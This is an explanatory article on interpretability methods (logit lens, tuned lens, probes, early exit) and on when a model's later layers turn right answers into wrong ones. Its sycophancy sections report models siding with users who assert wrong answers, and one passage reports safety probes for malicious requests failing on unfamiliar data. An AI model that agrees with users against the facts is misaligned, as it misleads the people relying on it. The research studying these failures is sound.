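# Should deployed AI systems read answers from intermediate layers when their outputs are distorted?

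## What does it mean to read an answer from an intermediate layer?

A language model continues text one small piece at a time, and it computes each piece through a series of similar calculations called layers. The user sees only the final output, which comes from the last layer. Each earlier layer, called an intermediate layer, produces a long list of numbers that researchers call an internal state or activation. Several methods can turn an internal state into an answer, and sometimes that answer is right when the final output is wrong. Anyone who runs such a system then has to decide whether to act on the earlier answer.

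A readout is anything that someone computes from a model's internal state and treats as information about the answer or the model. Different readouts measure different things, which is the source of much of the disagreement about using them.

### How an internal state builds up

Models read and write tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The small models that Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, describes have 24 to 32 layers and pick each token from a vocabulary of roughly 150,000. For every token the model holds one running vector. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) this vector has 1,536 entries. Each layer reads the vector, computes an adjustment and adds it:

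h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the internal state after l layers, and f is the next layer's calculation, which also uses the states of earlier tokens. Each layer adds to this state instead of overwriting it, so the state at any depth is the sum of what all the lower layers contributed.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix U, called the unembedding. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

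A state from layer 12 has as many entries as a state from the last layer, so an engineer can feed it directly to the unembedding, skipping the later layers, but the result may not mean anything.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens does just that. It applies the model's own last step to an intermediate state:

logit lens = softmax(U · norm(h(l)))

The logit lens treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing. The method dates from 2020 and requires no training, so its output doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of examples or labels. It worked reasonably well on OpenAI's GPT-2 but failed on several later models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read, rather than a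 guess at the next one. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words over others. This bias measured 4 to 5 bits for most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family.

Their explanation is that layers do not all use the same coordinates. The direction in the vector that stands for a given word drifts from one layer to the next, and the unembedding expects the coordinates of the last. The tuned lens adds a small correction for each layer, a matrix A and an offset b:

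tuned lens = softmax(U · norm(A · h(l) + b))

Belrose and colleagues set A and b by running ordinary text through the model and adjusting the correction until the lens's probabilities were as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. They did not use true answers. They chose this target so that training would not push the lens to learn anything the model had not. A tuned lens therefore predicts the model's final output from an intermediate layer.

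The correction makes a large difference. Kaplan read a 24-layer model at layer 12 and counted a token as acceptable if it was among the full model's most probable choices, which together hold 90 percent of the probability. The raw logit lens gave an acceptable token 0.3 to 1.4 percent of the time, depending on the kind of text, and a fitted matrix did so 61 to 78 percent of the time. Replacing the matrix with a small neural network with three times the parameters barely helped (64.5 percent against 63.8), which suggests that the missing information was not yet in the state. The fit also depends on the kind of text used. A matrix fitted on prose alone scored 66 percent on prose and 17 percent on computer code, but one fitted on prose, code and a third kind of text did nearly as well on each as a matrix fitted on that kind alone.

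Newer tools extend this approach. The Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for words the model is disposed to use, whether next or later, and natural language autoencoders turn internal states into prose.

### Probes

A probe drops the model's own last step altogether. It is a small classifier that takes an internal state as input and predicts a label which somebody has supplied from outside. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the linear version its usual form:

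probe = softmax(W · h(l) + b)

They fitted W and b to the correct labels without changing the model, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, one of the photograph classifiers they studied, the probe's error rate fell almost without interruption from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block they measured.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how language researchers took up probes to look for grammatical properties, but the label can be anything, such as whether a statement is true, whether an answer is correct, or whether a request is malicious. This freedom makes probes attractive for checking a deployed system, but it is also their weakness. While a logit lens can only show what the model's own last step would make of a state, a probe detects whatever pattern in the states best separated its training examples, and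 the model may not use that pattern when it answers.

### Early exit

In early exit, the system stops at an intermediate layer, takes the readout's top token as the answer and skips the remaining layers, usually to save time. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rule in the form most later work follows. After each layer, the system computes a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system stops and answers; if not, it runs the next layer. The simplest score is the probability of the top candidate. If no layer's score reaches the threshold, the system answers from the last layer as usual.

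Schuster and colleagues offered two ways to calibrate the early-exit threshold on sample prompts, and the choice between them determines what the early text has to match. One keeps the early text within a chosen distance of the full model's text, with a chosen probability such as 95 percent, and needs no correct answers. The other limits how much quality drops relative to reference answers, so it requires them. Most work on speed uses the first method, which can fail badly. In Kaplan's tests, three models each solved all 60 arithmetic problems when run in full, but only 10, 12 and 28 with early exit at half depth and a threshold of 0.7. The model that solved 12 had produced acceptable tokens 87 percent of the time on that material, its best result on any kind of text. Each answer ran to about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five gave the number, so errors in those five barely changed the average.

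Newer models tend to leave less room for stopping early. Schuster and colleagues used an eight-layer model and an idealised rule that always detected when an early token matched the final one. They needed an average of 1.53 layers per token, with almost no loss in summary quality. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) applied a similarly idealised rule to recent open models and allowed accuracy to drop by up to 5 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Meta's Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7 percent of its layers, Llama 3 8B 0.18 percent and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B 0.10 percent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was an exception, at 7.3 percent. Their paper, *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, also found that the tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant makes it settle on its output in even later layers.

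These figures probably understate what the states contain. Wei and colleagues read intermediate layers through the unembedding alone, which is the flawed logit lens method. Kaplan found far more at half depth by using fitted matrices. But the trend is still a reason not to assume that results from 2022 or 2023 apply to current models.

### What kind of answer comes out

A readout can deliver four different things, and success at one says little about the others:

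- the next word, out of the whole vocabulary;
- a choice among fixed options, such as A to D in an exam;
- a yes/no verdict on an answer that somebody else has proposed;
- a property of the text, such as "this request is harmful".

A model answering from an intermediate layer can do much better at choosing among given options than at writing out an answer. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) made unmodified models answer from their middle layer. Llama 2 13B dropped from 55.2 to 49.2 percent on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, but from 31.5 to 0.6 percent on NaturalQuestions, where the model has to write the answer out. They suggest this is because a multiple-choice question needs one token out of four candidates, while a written answer needs several out of thousands, and each wrong token makes later errors more likely. Llama 3 8B did poorly even on multiple-choice questions,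 falling from 66.5 to 27.6 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25.

Probes are usually used to read properties from a model's internal states, but they can fail on unfamiliar data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports results for probes trained to detect malicious requests in Google's Gemma 3 models. The probes were right 98.8 to 100 percent of the time on data like their training data, but only 7.5 to 34.2 percent of the time on two other collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. They had learned to detect something narrower than harmfulness.

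### Margins and AUC

For a yes/no verdict there is a convenient quantity that needs neither a probe nor an intermediate layer. The margin is the difference between the model's final scores for the two answers:

margin = score(YES) − score(NO)

If the system allows only YES and NO, a positive margin means YES and a negative one means NO. The margin also gives the probability of YES, which a one-word answer leaves out. That probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), so a margin of 0 means even odds and a margin of 3 means about a 95 percent chance of YES.

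Suppose a model judges six proposed conclusions, three valid and three invalid. The valid ones get margins of 5, 4 and 2, and the invalid ones get 3, 1.5 and 1. All six margins are positive, so the model says YES every time and is right half the time. Yet the valid conclusions mostly have larger margins. AUC (area under the curve) measures this as the fraction of valid-invalid pairs in which the valid conclusion has the higher margin. Here that is eight of nine pairs (the exception is 2 against 3), so the AUC is about 0.89. A score that carries no information gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. If the system said YES only to margins above 3.5, it would get five of the six right.

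In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and one change of meaning had made the other half invalid. The model output YES every time. The margin between its final scores for YES and NO still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. A probe on an intermediate layer, which the researchers had fitted to the true verdicts on other arguments, reached 0.964. Most of the information the probe found was therefore already in the final scores, but anyone who compared the probe only with the YES answers would conclude that the model was hiding nearly all of it.

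AUC measures only ranking. A monitor with an AUC of 0.96 still needs a cut-off to accept or reject anything, and a cut-off that suits one set of questions may not suit another.

### One question, layer by layer

An invented example shows how the readouts can differ. A model with four layers is asked "Is 91 a prime number?" and can answer YES or NO. The correct answer is NO, because 91 is 7 times 13. The table gives the probability of NO from each readout, and the remaining probability is on YES. The probe was trained on other questions about numbers, with the correct answers as labels.

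| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 4 (last) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

The final output is YES, with a probability of 0.70 and a margin of about 0.85. After layer 3, the logit lens gives NO, with a margin of about −1.4.

The tuned lens also gives NO at layer 3, with a higher probability of 0.92. Because the lens is fitted to predict the model's final output, this is a forecast that the model will end on NO, and the forecast is wrong. Someone who prefers the NO is assuming that the lens mispredicted the output but gave the correct answer. That can happen if the last layer turns a correct answer into a wrong one, but the way the lens is fitted doesn't guarantee it.

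The probe's 0.95, by contrast, means that states like this one mostly came from questions whose correct answer was NO. The probe does not predict the model's behaviour, so its score can still be 0.88 at the last layer when the model answers YES. The score may reflect a judgement inside the model that is lost in the final step. It may also reflect a pattern the probe itself learned, such as most odd numbers in its training questions being composite.

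The answer from early exit depends on the threshold, and a higher threshold does not guarantee a better answer. With the tuned lens as readout and a threshold of 0.6, the system stops after layer 1 and answers YES. At 0.9 it stops after layer 3 and answers NO. At 0.95 it does not stop early, and it answers YES again.

### Replacing and auditing

If the system detects that layer 3 and the final output disagree, it can either replace the final output or audit it. Replacing means giving the user the readout's answer, NO, instead of the final output. Auditing means using the readout to check the final output, which stays in place unless a further step, such as a second attempt, a search, a human reviewer, or a warning to the user, changes it.

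*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can replace the final layer's answer with an earlier layer's. It answers from the first layer that is confident enough. If none is, it answers the question without the material the user supplied. The system is meant to address overthinking, in which accuracy peaks at an intermediate layer and falls in later ones.

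A readout that is wrong more often than right when it disagrees with the final output can still be useful for auditing, but replacing the output with it makes the service less accurate. Suppose the two disagree on fifty of a thousand yes/no questions, with the readout right on twenty and the output right on thirty. Replacement corrects twenty answers but makes thirty correct ones wrong. An auditor can instead send all fifty to a competent reviewer, who corrects the twenty errors and leaves the other thirty answers unchanged. Auditing requires running the full model and reviewing the disagreements, and it misses errors that the readout and the output share.

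### Drafting early, verifying late

One use of early answers doesn't require deciding which layer to trust, because the full model checks them. In speculative decoding, a fast and less accurate process drafts several tokens, and the full model then checks them all in a single pass, which takes much less time than writing them one by one. The draft usually comes from a second, smaller model, but Elhoushi and colleagues use the early layers of the model itself. If the early layers propose four tokens, the remaining layers process all four together, and the system compares each with the token the full model would have chosen. If the first two match and the third does not, the system keeps the first two, replaces the third with the full model's token, discards the fourth, and starts a new draft from there.

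They reached speeds between 1.34 and 2.16 times the normal rate. To make early layers usable as drafters, they first trained the model with layers skipped at random and wrong predictions penalised at every depth. This reduced the quality of Llama 2's final output only slightly, but Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from 66.5 to 60.5. *Draft & Verify* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoided extra training. It drafts by skipping some of the middle layers and keeping the last ones, and it reached up to 1.99 times the normal speed.

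Strict verification gives a guarantee that plain early exit lacks. *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues, 2024) states that the output has exactly the same distribution as a sample from the full model, so a poor draft only slows generation. The same guarantee means the method can't correct a final output that is itself wrong. Wherever early and late layers disagree, the system discards the early token, even when it was the better one.

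## When do later layers turn a right answer into a wrong one?

Later layers usually make answers more accurate when the prompt is sound. They do work that an early readout misses, including settling on an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens shows no clear favourite among the four options of an MMLU question in the first ten layers. Wang, Li and colleagues found in *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) that a preference for the correct option forms around layers 16 to 19.

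Later layers also put the answer into the form the user asked for. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models with 8 billion parameters translate single words. For about 92 percent of the correct translations, a correct word in another language, most often English, had already appeared in an intermediate layer. The requested language became dominant only in about the last four layers.

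Later layers also draw on the rest of the prompt, such as solved examples, documents and the user's remarks. This helps when the material is right but harms the answer when it is wrong. Developers intend some late changes, such as refusals, so a disagreement between an early layer and a late one doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong.

### False labels in the prompt

The idea that a network can reach a right answer and then replace it with a wrong one comes from work on image classifiers. In 2019 Kaya, Hong and Dumitras described classifiers that had the correct label at an internal layer but a wrong one at the end, and called this overthinking. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) applied the term to language models, and its experiment is still the main one on the question.

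They used prompts that put solved examples before the question. A prompt might contain forty film reviews, each labelled Positive or Negative, followed by a new review for the model to label. The labels were all correct in one condition and all consistently wrong in the other, so that every favourable review was labelled Negative. The researchers used fourteen datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, inference between sentences, and topic, and added an artificial task of sorting objects into plants, sports and animals. The eleven models had between 410 million and 20 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, four Pythia models, Llama 2 7B, and versions of the first three further trained to follow instructions.

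The researchers used the logit lens to read a prediction at every layer. Because models are often biased towards one label whatever the question, they checked whether the right label had a higher probability than that label typically got across the dataset.

As expected, false labels made GPT-J's final output less accurate. With forty examples, its accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct labels. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples implied, which means it was copying the pattern and not just making random errors.

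In the early layers, though, accuracy was similar with correct and false labels. The two separated at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, where the gap first reaches half its final size. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. It came at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and from layer 13 to layer 17 in Llama 2 7B.

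The researchers then removed all layers after a chosen point and took the answer from there. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the fourteen datasets.

| Model | Last layer kept | False labels, full model | False labels, cut | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 30 of 48 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 16 of 28 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
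| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32 of 44 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

GPT-J gained ten points, a little over a third of what it had lost to the false labels. The other two gained 2.7 and 0.9 points. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so on these averages alone, only GPT-J's gain is clearly more than noise. However, the direction of the effect was consistent. Llama 2 7B did better on every dataset when cut after layer 19, and each of the other models had a cut that helped on at least 11 of 16 tasks. But the helpful depth ranged from layer 5 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B to layer 36 of 48 in GPT2-XL, so an engineer would have to find it separately for each model.

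With correct labels, cutting the layers lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. So on classification tasks like these, most of the normal rise in accuracy happens well before the last layer. This isn't true when a model has to write out its answer. Llama 2 13B, for example, lost nearly all its accuracy on NaturalQuestions.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. Halawi and colleagues tried one dataset of film reviews in 15 formats. With ten of them, accuracy rose and then fell. With four it did not, and the remaining one gave poor results regardless of the labels.

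### The heads that copy

Each layer has attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token's state separately. In GPT-J, switching off only the late attention heads raised accuracy under false labels to 47.6 percent, almost the same as removing whole layers, while switching off only the late feed-forward blocks left it at 38.0 percent. So the damage came mostly from information the late heads brought in from earlier in the prompt.

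Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that fetch false labels in particular. In the sorting task, with "beet" as the new item, such a head attends to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". If those labels all read "sport", it makes "sport" more likely as the answer. The researchers call these false induction heads, and they scored every head for this behaviour:

score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

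High scores began to appear around the critical layer, plausibly because a head can pick out examples of the same class only after earlier layers have identified each example's class.

The score shows only a correlation, so the researchers tested for a causal effect by setting the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1 percent of the total, to zero. Across the fourteen datasets, this closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between false and correct labels, and it lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points when the labels were correct. Zeroing five random heads had little effect. The researchers had chosen the heads using only the sorting task, so the heads evidently serve the same function across many tasks.

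This is good evidence that the heads cause part of the loss in GPT-J, the only model in which the researchers removed them. Most of the gap remained, perhaps because other components contribute or because zeroing a head disturbs the layers that follow. Removing the five heads also had a smaller effect with less extreme prompts, closing 15 percent of the gap when half the labels were correct.

### One bad example among eight

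These models could often classify a review without any examples, so the intermediate layers could hold the right answer before the false labels took effect. Halawi and colleagues also replaced Positive and Negative with A and B, which mean nothing until the examples define them. With these labels and false examples, stopping early did no better than guessing.

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied tasks that depend on the examples in this way. In one, the model must work out which arithmetic operation the examples use. In the other, it must learn invented words for real things, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". The four models they tested, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and performed at chance without examples.

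The researchers then falsified a single example and left the others correct. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, and it fell even with seven correct examples alongside the false one. In the arithmetic task, the false rule accounted for 81 percent of the answers that changed from right to wrong in Qwen3-4B and 71 percent of those in Llama 3.2 3B.

Probes detected both the correct rule and the false one from the early and middle layers on. This shows the information was present, but not that the model was using it. For the logit lens, the researchers changed the prompt to ask for the rule itself. Both rules had almost no probability until late in the network, where they rose together. At the last layer, the correct rule averaged 0.39 and the false one 0.22. When all the examples were correct, the averages were 0.53 and zero. The correct rule was more probable than the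 false one at every depth where either had a noticeable probability.

These averages show nothing like the early peak in GPT-J, though they can hide reversals on individual questions. A system that stopped at an intermediate layer would have two candidate rules and little basis for choosing between them.

Masking attention heads showed that both stages of the process matter. One group of heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attends heavily to a particular position among the examples and changes its output sharply when the example there is false. A second group, mostly in late layers, reduces support for the correct rule. Masking five to ten heads from the first group improved accuracy by up to 11.1 percent in relative terms, and masking the second group improved it by up to 10.3 percent, while masking random heads lowered accuracy. The largest gains came from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-0.6B.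 Llama 3.1 8B improved by at most 4.6 percent and Qwen3-4B by at most 1.9 percent.

### When a user asserts a wrong answer

Models often agree with a user who is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Wang and colleagues put a remark such as "I believe the right answer is B" before MMLU questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models of about 7 billion parameters chose that option 63.7 percent of the time on average. The rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

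In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion seems to have kept the right answer from forming. With the opinion in the prompt, the model did not strongly prefer the correct option at any layer, and by about layer 19 the user's option was dominant. The paper's title suggests a different process, in which a right answer forms and is then lost.

They tested for a cause with activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. When they copied the state from a run without an opinion into a run with one, Llama's rate of agreement fell by 36 percent. The reverse swap produced agreement where there had been little. However, they made the swap at layer 32, the last one. The state there contains the result of all the model's earlier processing, so replacing it is bound to change the answer and is weak evidence of where the problem began.

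*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a later study, patched one layer at a time. It first located where the model retrieves its answer by patching between runs in which the options had swapped labels. The effect was near zero before layer 17 and then jumped. When the study patched between runs with and without the misleading opinion, the effect began at around layer 12. The opinion was therefore influencing the outcome about five layers before the model had retrieved an answer, so an engineer could not read this model's answer from a layer that the opinion had not yet affected. In Gemma 3, probes for sycophancy reached 99.6 percent accuracy at layer 15, according to *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), a correlational result that also points to the middle of the network.

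Stronger pressure can make the readout wrong as well as the output. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a model with 32 layers answered 400 multiple-choice questions while either a user or a group of simulated peers pushed a wrong answer. The model yielded to a direct assertion by the user 44 percent of the time. When the peers' verdict was presented as a software tool's output, it yielded in up to 99.75 percent of cases, and the logit lens showed the shift starting around layers 14 to 16. The researchers also trained probes on ordinary questions to identify the correct option. The last-layer probe was right 35.5 percent of the time under the user's assertion, somewhat above the 25 percent expected from guessing, but only 0.5 percent of the time under the peers' verdict.

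Some evidence suggests that models register a user's mistake even when they go along with it. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared the attention heads that respond most to false statements with those that respond most to a user's wrong belief. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40 to 87 percent of the top heads were the same. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised agreement with wrong users from 28 to 81 percent, but accuracy at judging plain statements only went from 69 to 70 percent. So these heads help that model disagree with wrong users, but it can judge plain statements without them.

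The effect doesn't always go in the same direction. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every wrong user, and silencing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points. An auditor could also use a signal that the user is mistaken to flag replies for checking, but the signal doesn't provide a right answer to replace them with.

### The right answer in the wrong language

The clearest cases of later layers turning a right answer into a wrong one come from questions in languages other than English. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M for facts in up to twelve languages. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 had the English word "Ottawa" in its intermediate layers but answered "Toronto" in Chinese. On average, when the models answered wrongly, the correct answer rose in rank through the middle layers, and the wrong answer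 overtook it during the switch to the target language. In Llama 2, that switch began around layer 28 of 32.

They replaced the final layers with a linear formula, fitted for each language on questions that the model had answered correctly. In Llama 2, the formula took over from layer 30. Average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 percent in Llama 2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 percent in BLOOM, which suggests that the bypassed layers had been causing some of the errors. Skipping layers helped only with a suitable replacement, though. When they tried the most direct method, reading the top word at the same layer with the logit lens and running it through a translation program, accuracy was 13.9 percent in Llama 2 and 15.7 percent in BLOOM.

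How many errors can be recovered this way depends on the task. In Bafna and colleagues' test of single-word translation, with 3 source and 36 target languages, failure at the final translation step explained more than half the errors in 65 percent of language pairs for Aya-23-8B and 78 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. This failure was most common when the target language had little training data. Their count is generous because they treated a word as solved if any of several late intermediate layers contained a correct translation in any language except the source. A deployed system would have to pick the right layer and language. The study also made no intervention, so it shows only a correlation.

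Facts are harder to recover than words. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on 2,862 facts in six languages. The model got 21.3 percent right. The correct English answer appeared inside the model in only 21.7 percent of the errors, so reading from a different layer would not have helped with the rest.

When the correct English answer was present, Lu and colleagues could often get the model to translate it correctly without skipping any layers. They took the average difference between the model's internal states when translating and when recalling facts, and added it to the state at layer 21. This raised the share of correct English answers that the model converted into correct final answers from 39.6 to 67.7 percent. The later layers were evidently able to translate these answers, but the question alone had not prompted them to do it well. Stopping before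 those layers would have given up their ability to translate.

### Larger and newer models

Halawi and colleagues saw no sign that overthinking depends on model size, but the largest model they tested had 20 billion parameters. The evidence from bigger models is mixed. Pandey used the logit lens to compare questions where a model resisted a user who was wrong with questions where it gave in. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference peaked at layer 19 of 26, at more than twice its final size. In Mistral 7B, it peaked at layer 30 of 32. In Llama 3.1 70B, it grew all the way to the last layer.

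Even in the small models, the peak is the depth where the two groups of questions differed most. It doesn't show that the model favoured the right answer on the questions where it later gave in.

Further training can also remove much of this sycophancy. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with wrong users 39 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base and newer training, did so 3.5 percent of the time, though it still had most of the shared heads. A readout designed to correct sycophancy in Llama 3.1 would have few such errors to correct in Llama 3.3.

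Translation failures may persist longer as models improve. When Bafna and colleagues repeated their tests on four language pairs with Llama 3.1 70B, the final answers improved, but translation failures still accounted for a large share of the remaining errors. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that newer models, including Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick, also answer factual questions differently depending on the language. That study measured the variation in the models' outputs, so the result doesn't show whether their intermediate layers held better answers.

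Models of similar size can also differ. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares agreement on matters of fact with agreement on matters of opinion. Their internal representations look similar in Gemma 3 12B but more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B, so a readout that detects both kinds of agreement in one model may miss one kind in another.

These studies traced the internal workings of open-weight models only, since the methods need access to internal states, and the largest of these models has 72 billion parameters. The layer-by-layer curves mostly describe the moment before a model gives a label, a letter or a short answer. They don't show what happens when a model first writes pages of reasoning, where an early mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it.

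## How much do models know that their answers do not show?

In the reversals described so far, the right answer ranked first at some layer before a wrong one overtook it. An internal state can also contain information about which answer is right even if that answer never ranks first. Researchers say a model has hidden knowledge when they can recover correct answers better from its internal states than from its output.

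Estimates of models' hidden knowledge range from very large to almost none. Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare internal states with different outputs. It is fairly easy to get more information from internal states than from the model's text, because a one-word answer leaves out so much, but harder to get more than the probabilities behind the text provide. An operator can read those probabilities without access to any intermediate layer.

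### Ranking answers instead of asking for one

The main evidence for a large gap comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They thought a single reply was a poor measure of knowledge, since it can change with the phrasing of the question or the method of picking tokens. Instead they collected many candidate answers to each question, scored them all, and paired every correct candidate with every incorrect one:

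K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K resembles AUC but compares answers to the same question. Its value depends on how the answers are scored. Gekhman and colleagues tried three scores that use only output probabilities: the probability that the model generates the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They compared these with a linear probe on an internal state. If the probe has a higher K than every output score, the difference counts as hidden knowledge.

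One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B scored six candidate answers as follows.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
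| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually answer BMW, yet the probe ranked the two correct names highest. But it scored neither above 0.5, so using it as a yes/no check with the usual cut-off would have rejected all six names.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe's training questions shared no people, companies or works with the test questions, so it could not have learned the answers in training. In all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of question, the probe had a higher K than any output score. The average gap was 40 percent in relative terms, so if the best output score ranked 50 percent of the pairs correctly, a probe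 with that gap would rank 70 percent correctly. The gap was 14 percent in Llama 3 8B, 48 percent in Mistral 7B and 57 percent in Gemma 2 9B. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5 percent.

P(True) was the best output score in every case, and Llama's gap is small because of it. The probe beat Llama's other two output scores by a considerably larger margin. So some of the knowledge that seems hidden when Llama has to produce an answer can be accessed by asking it to check one.

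Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound, since a better probe might find more, but a better output score would shrink the gap. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and they tested only three. The 40 percent gap is between a probe trained on labelled examples and three output scores with no such training, so it could turn out larger or smaller with other methods.

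### Right answers that the model never gives

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the sampled ones. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong one.

These models could evidently recognise some answers they could not recall. A deployed system cannot benefit from this directly, because nobody can add the correct answer to its list of candidate answers. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2 percent of the time on average. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from 1,000 candidates raised that to 23.7 percent, while choosing the most probable candidate, which needs no internal access, raised it to 22.3 percent. If the list had always included the correct answer, choosing by probe score would have been right 32.0 percent of the time.

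An earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), got larger gains from far fewer samples. It drew 30 answers per question and used a probe to select one. The table gives accuracy in percent on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and short arithmetic problems.

| Model and task | Ordinary answer | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, trivia | 63 | 67 | 71 |
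| Mistral 7B Instruct, arithmetic | 55 | 57 | 70 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, trivia | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, arithmetic | 89 | 91 | 91 |

Choosing the most frequent answer is the fairer baseline, since it also uses all 30 samples. Compared with that baseline, the probe gained 13 points in one case, 2 to 4 in two others and none in the fourth. In the version of Mistral 7B without instruction training, the probe's choices on trivia were slightly less accurate than the ordinary answers (62 percent against 63).

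The probe helped most where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Orgad and colleagues picked out trivia questions to which Mistral 7B Instruct gave one wrong answer at least half the time but the right answer at least once. The model's ordinary answers to these questions were right 11 percent of the time, while the probe's choices were right 53 percent of the time. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once. The probe chose Blaenavon, the correct answer.

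That example also shows why the 53 percent should be interpreted with caution. The 30 samples contained only two different towns, so choosing between them at random would be right half the time, while a majority vote would always be wrong. Part of the gain in this group may therefore come from no longer following the majority. Orgad and colleagues offer the probe as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to correct errors.

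### One probe for each kind of question

How well a probe does depends on which token it reads. Orgad and colleagues found that the signal in a long reply was clearest at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. At that position, their probe separated Mistral 7B Instruct's right trivia answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.85, against 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities. On arithmetic, the figures were 0.92 and 0.71. The gaps were smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 0.83 against 0.79 on trivia and 0.95 against 0.89 on arithmetic.

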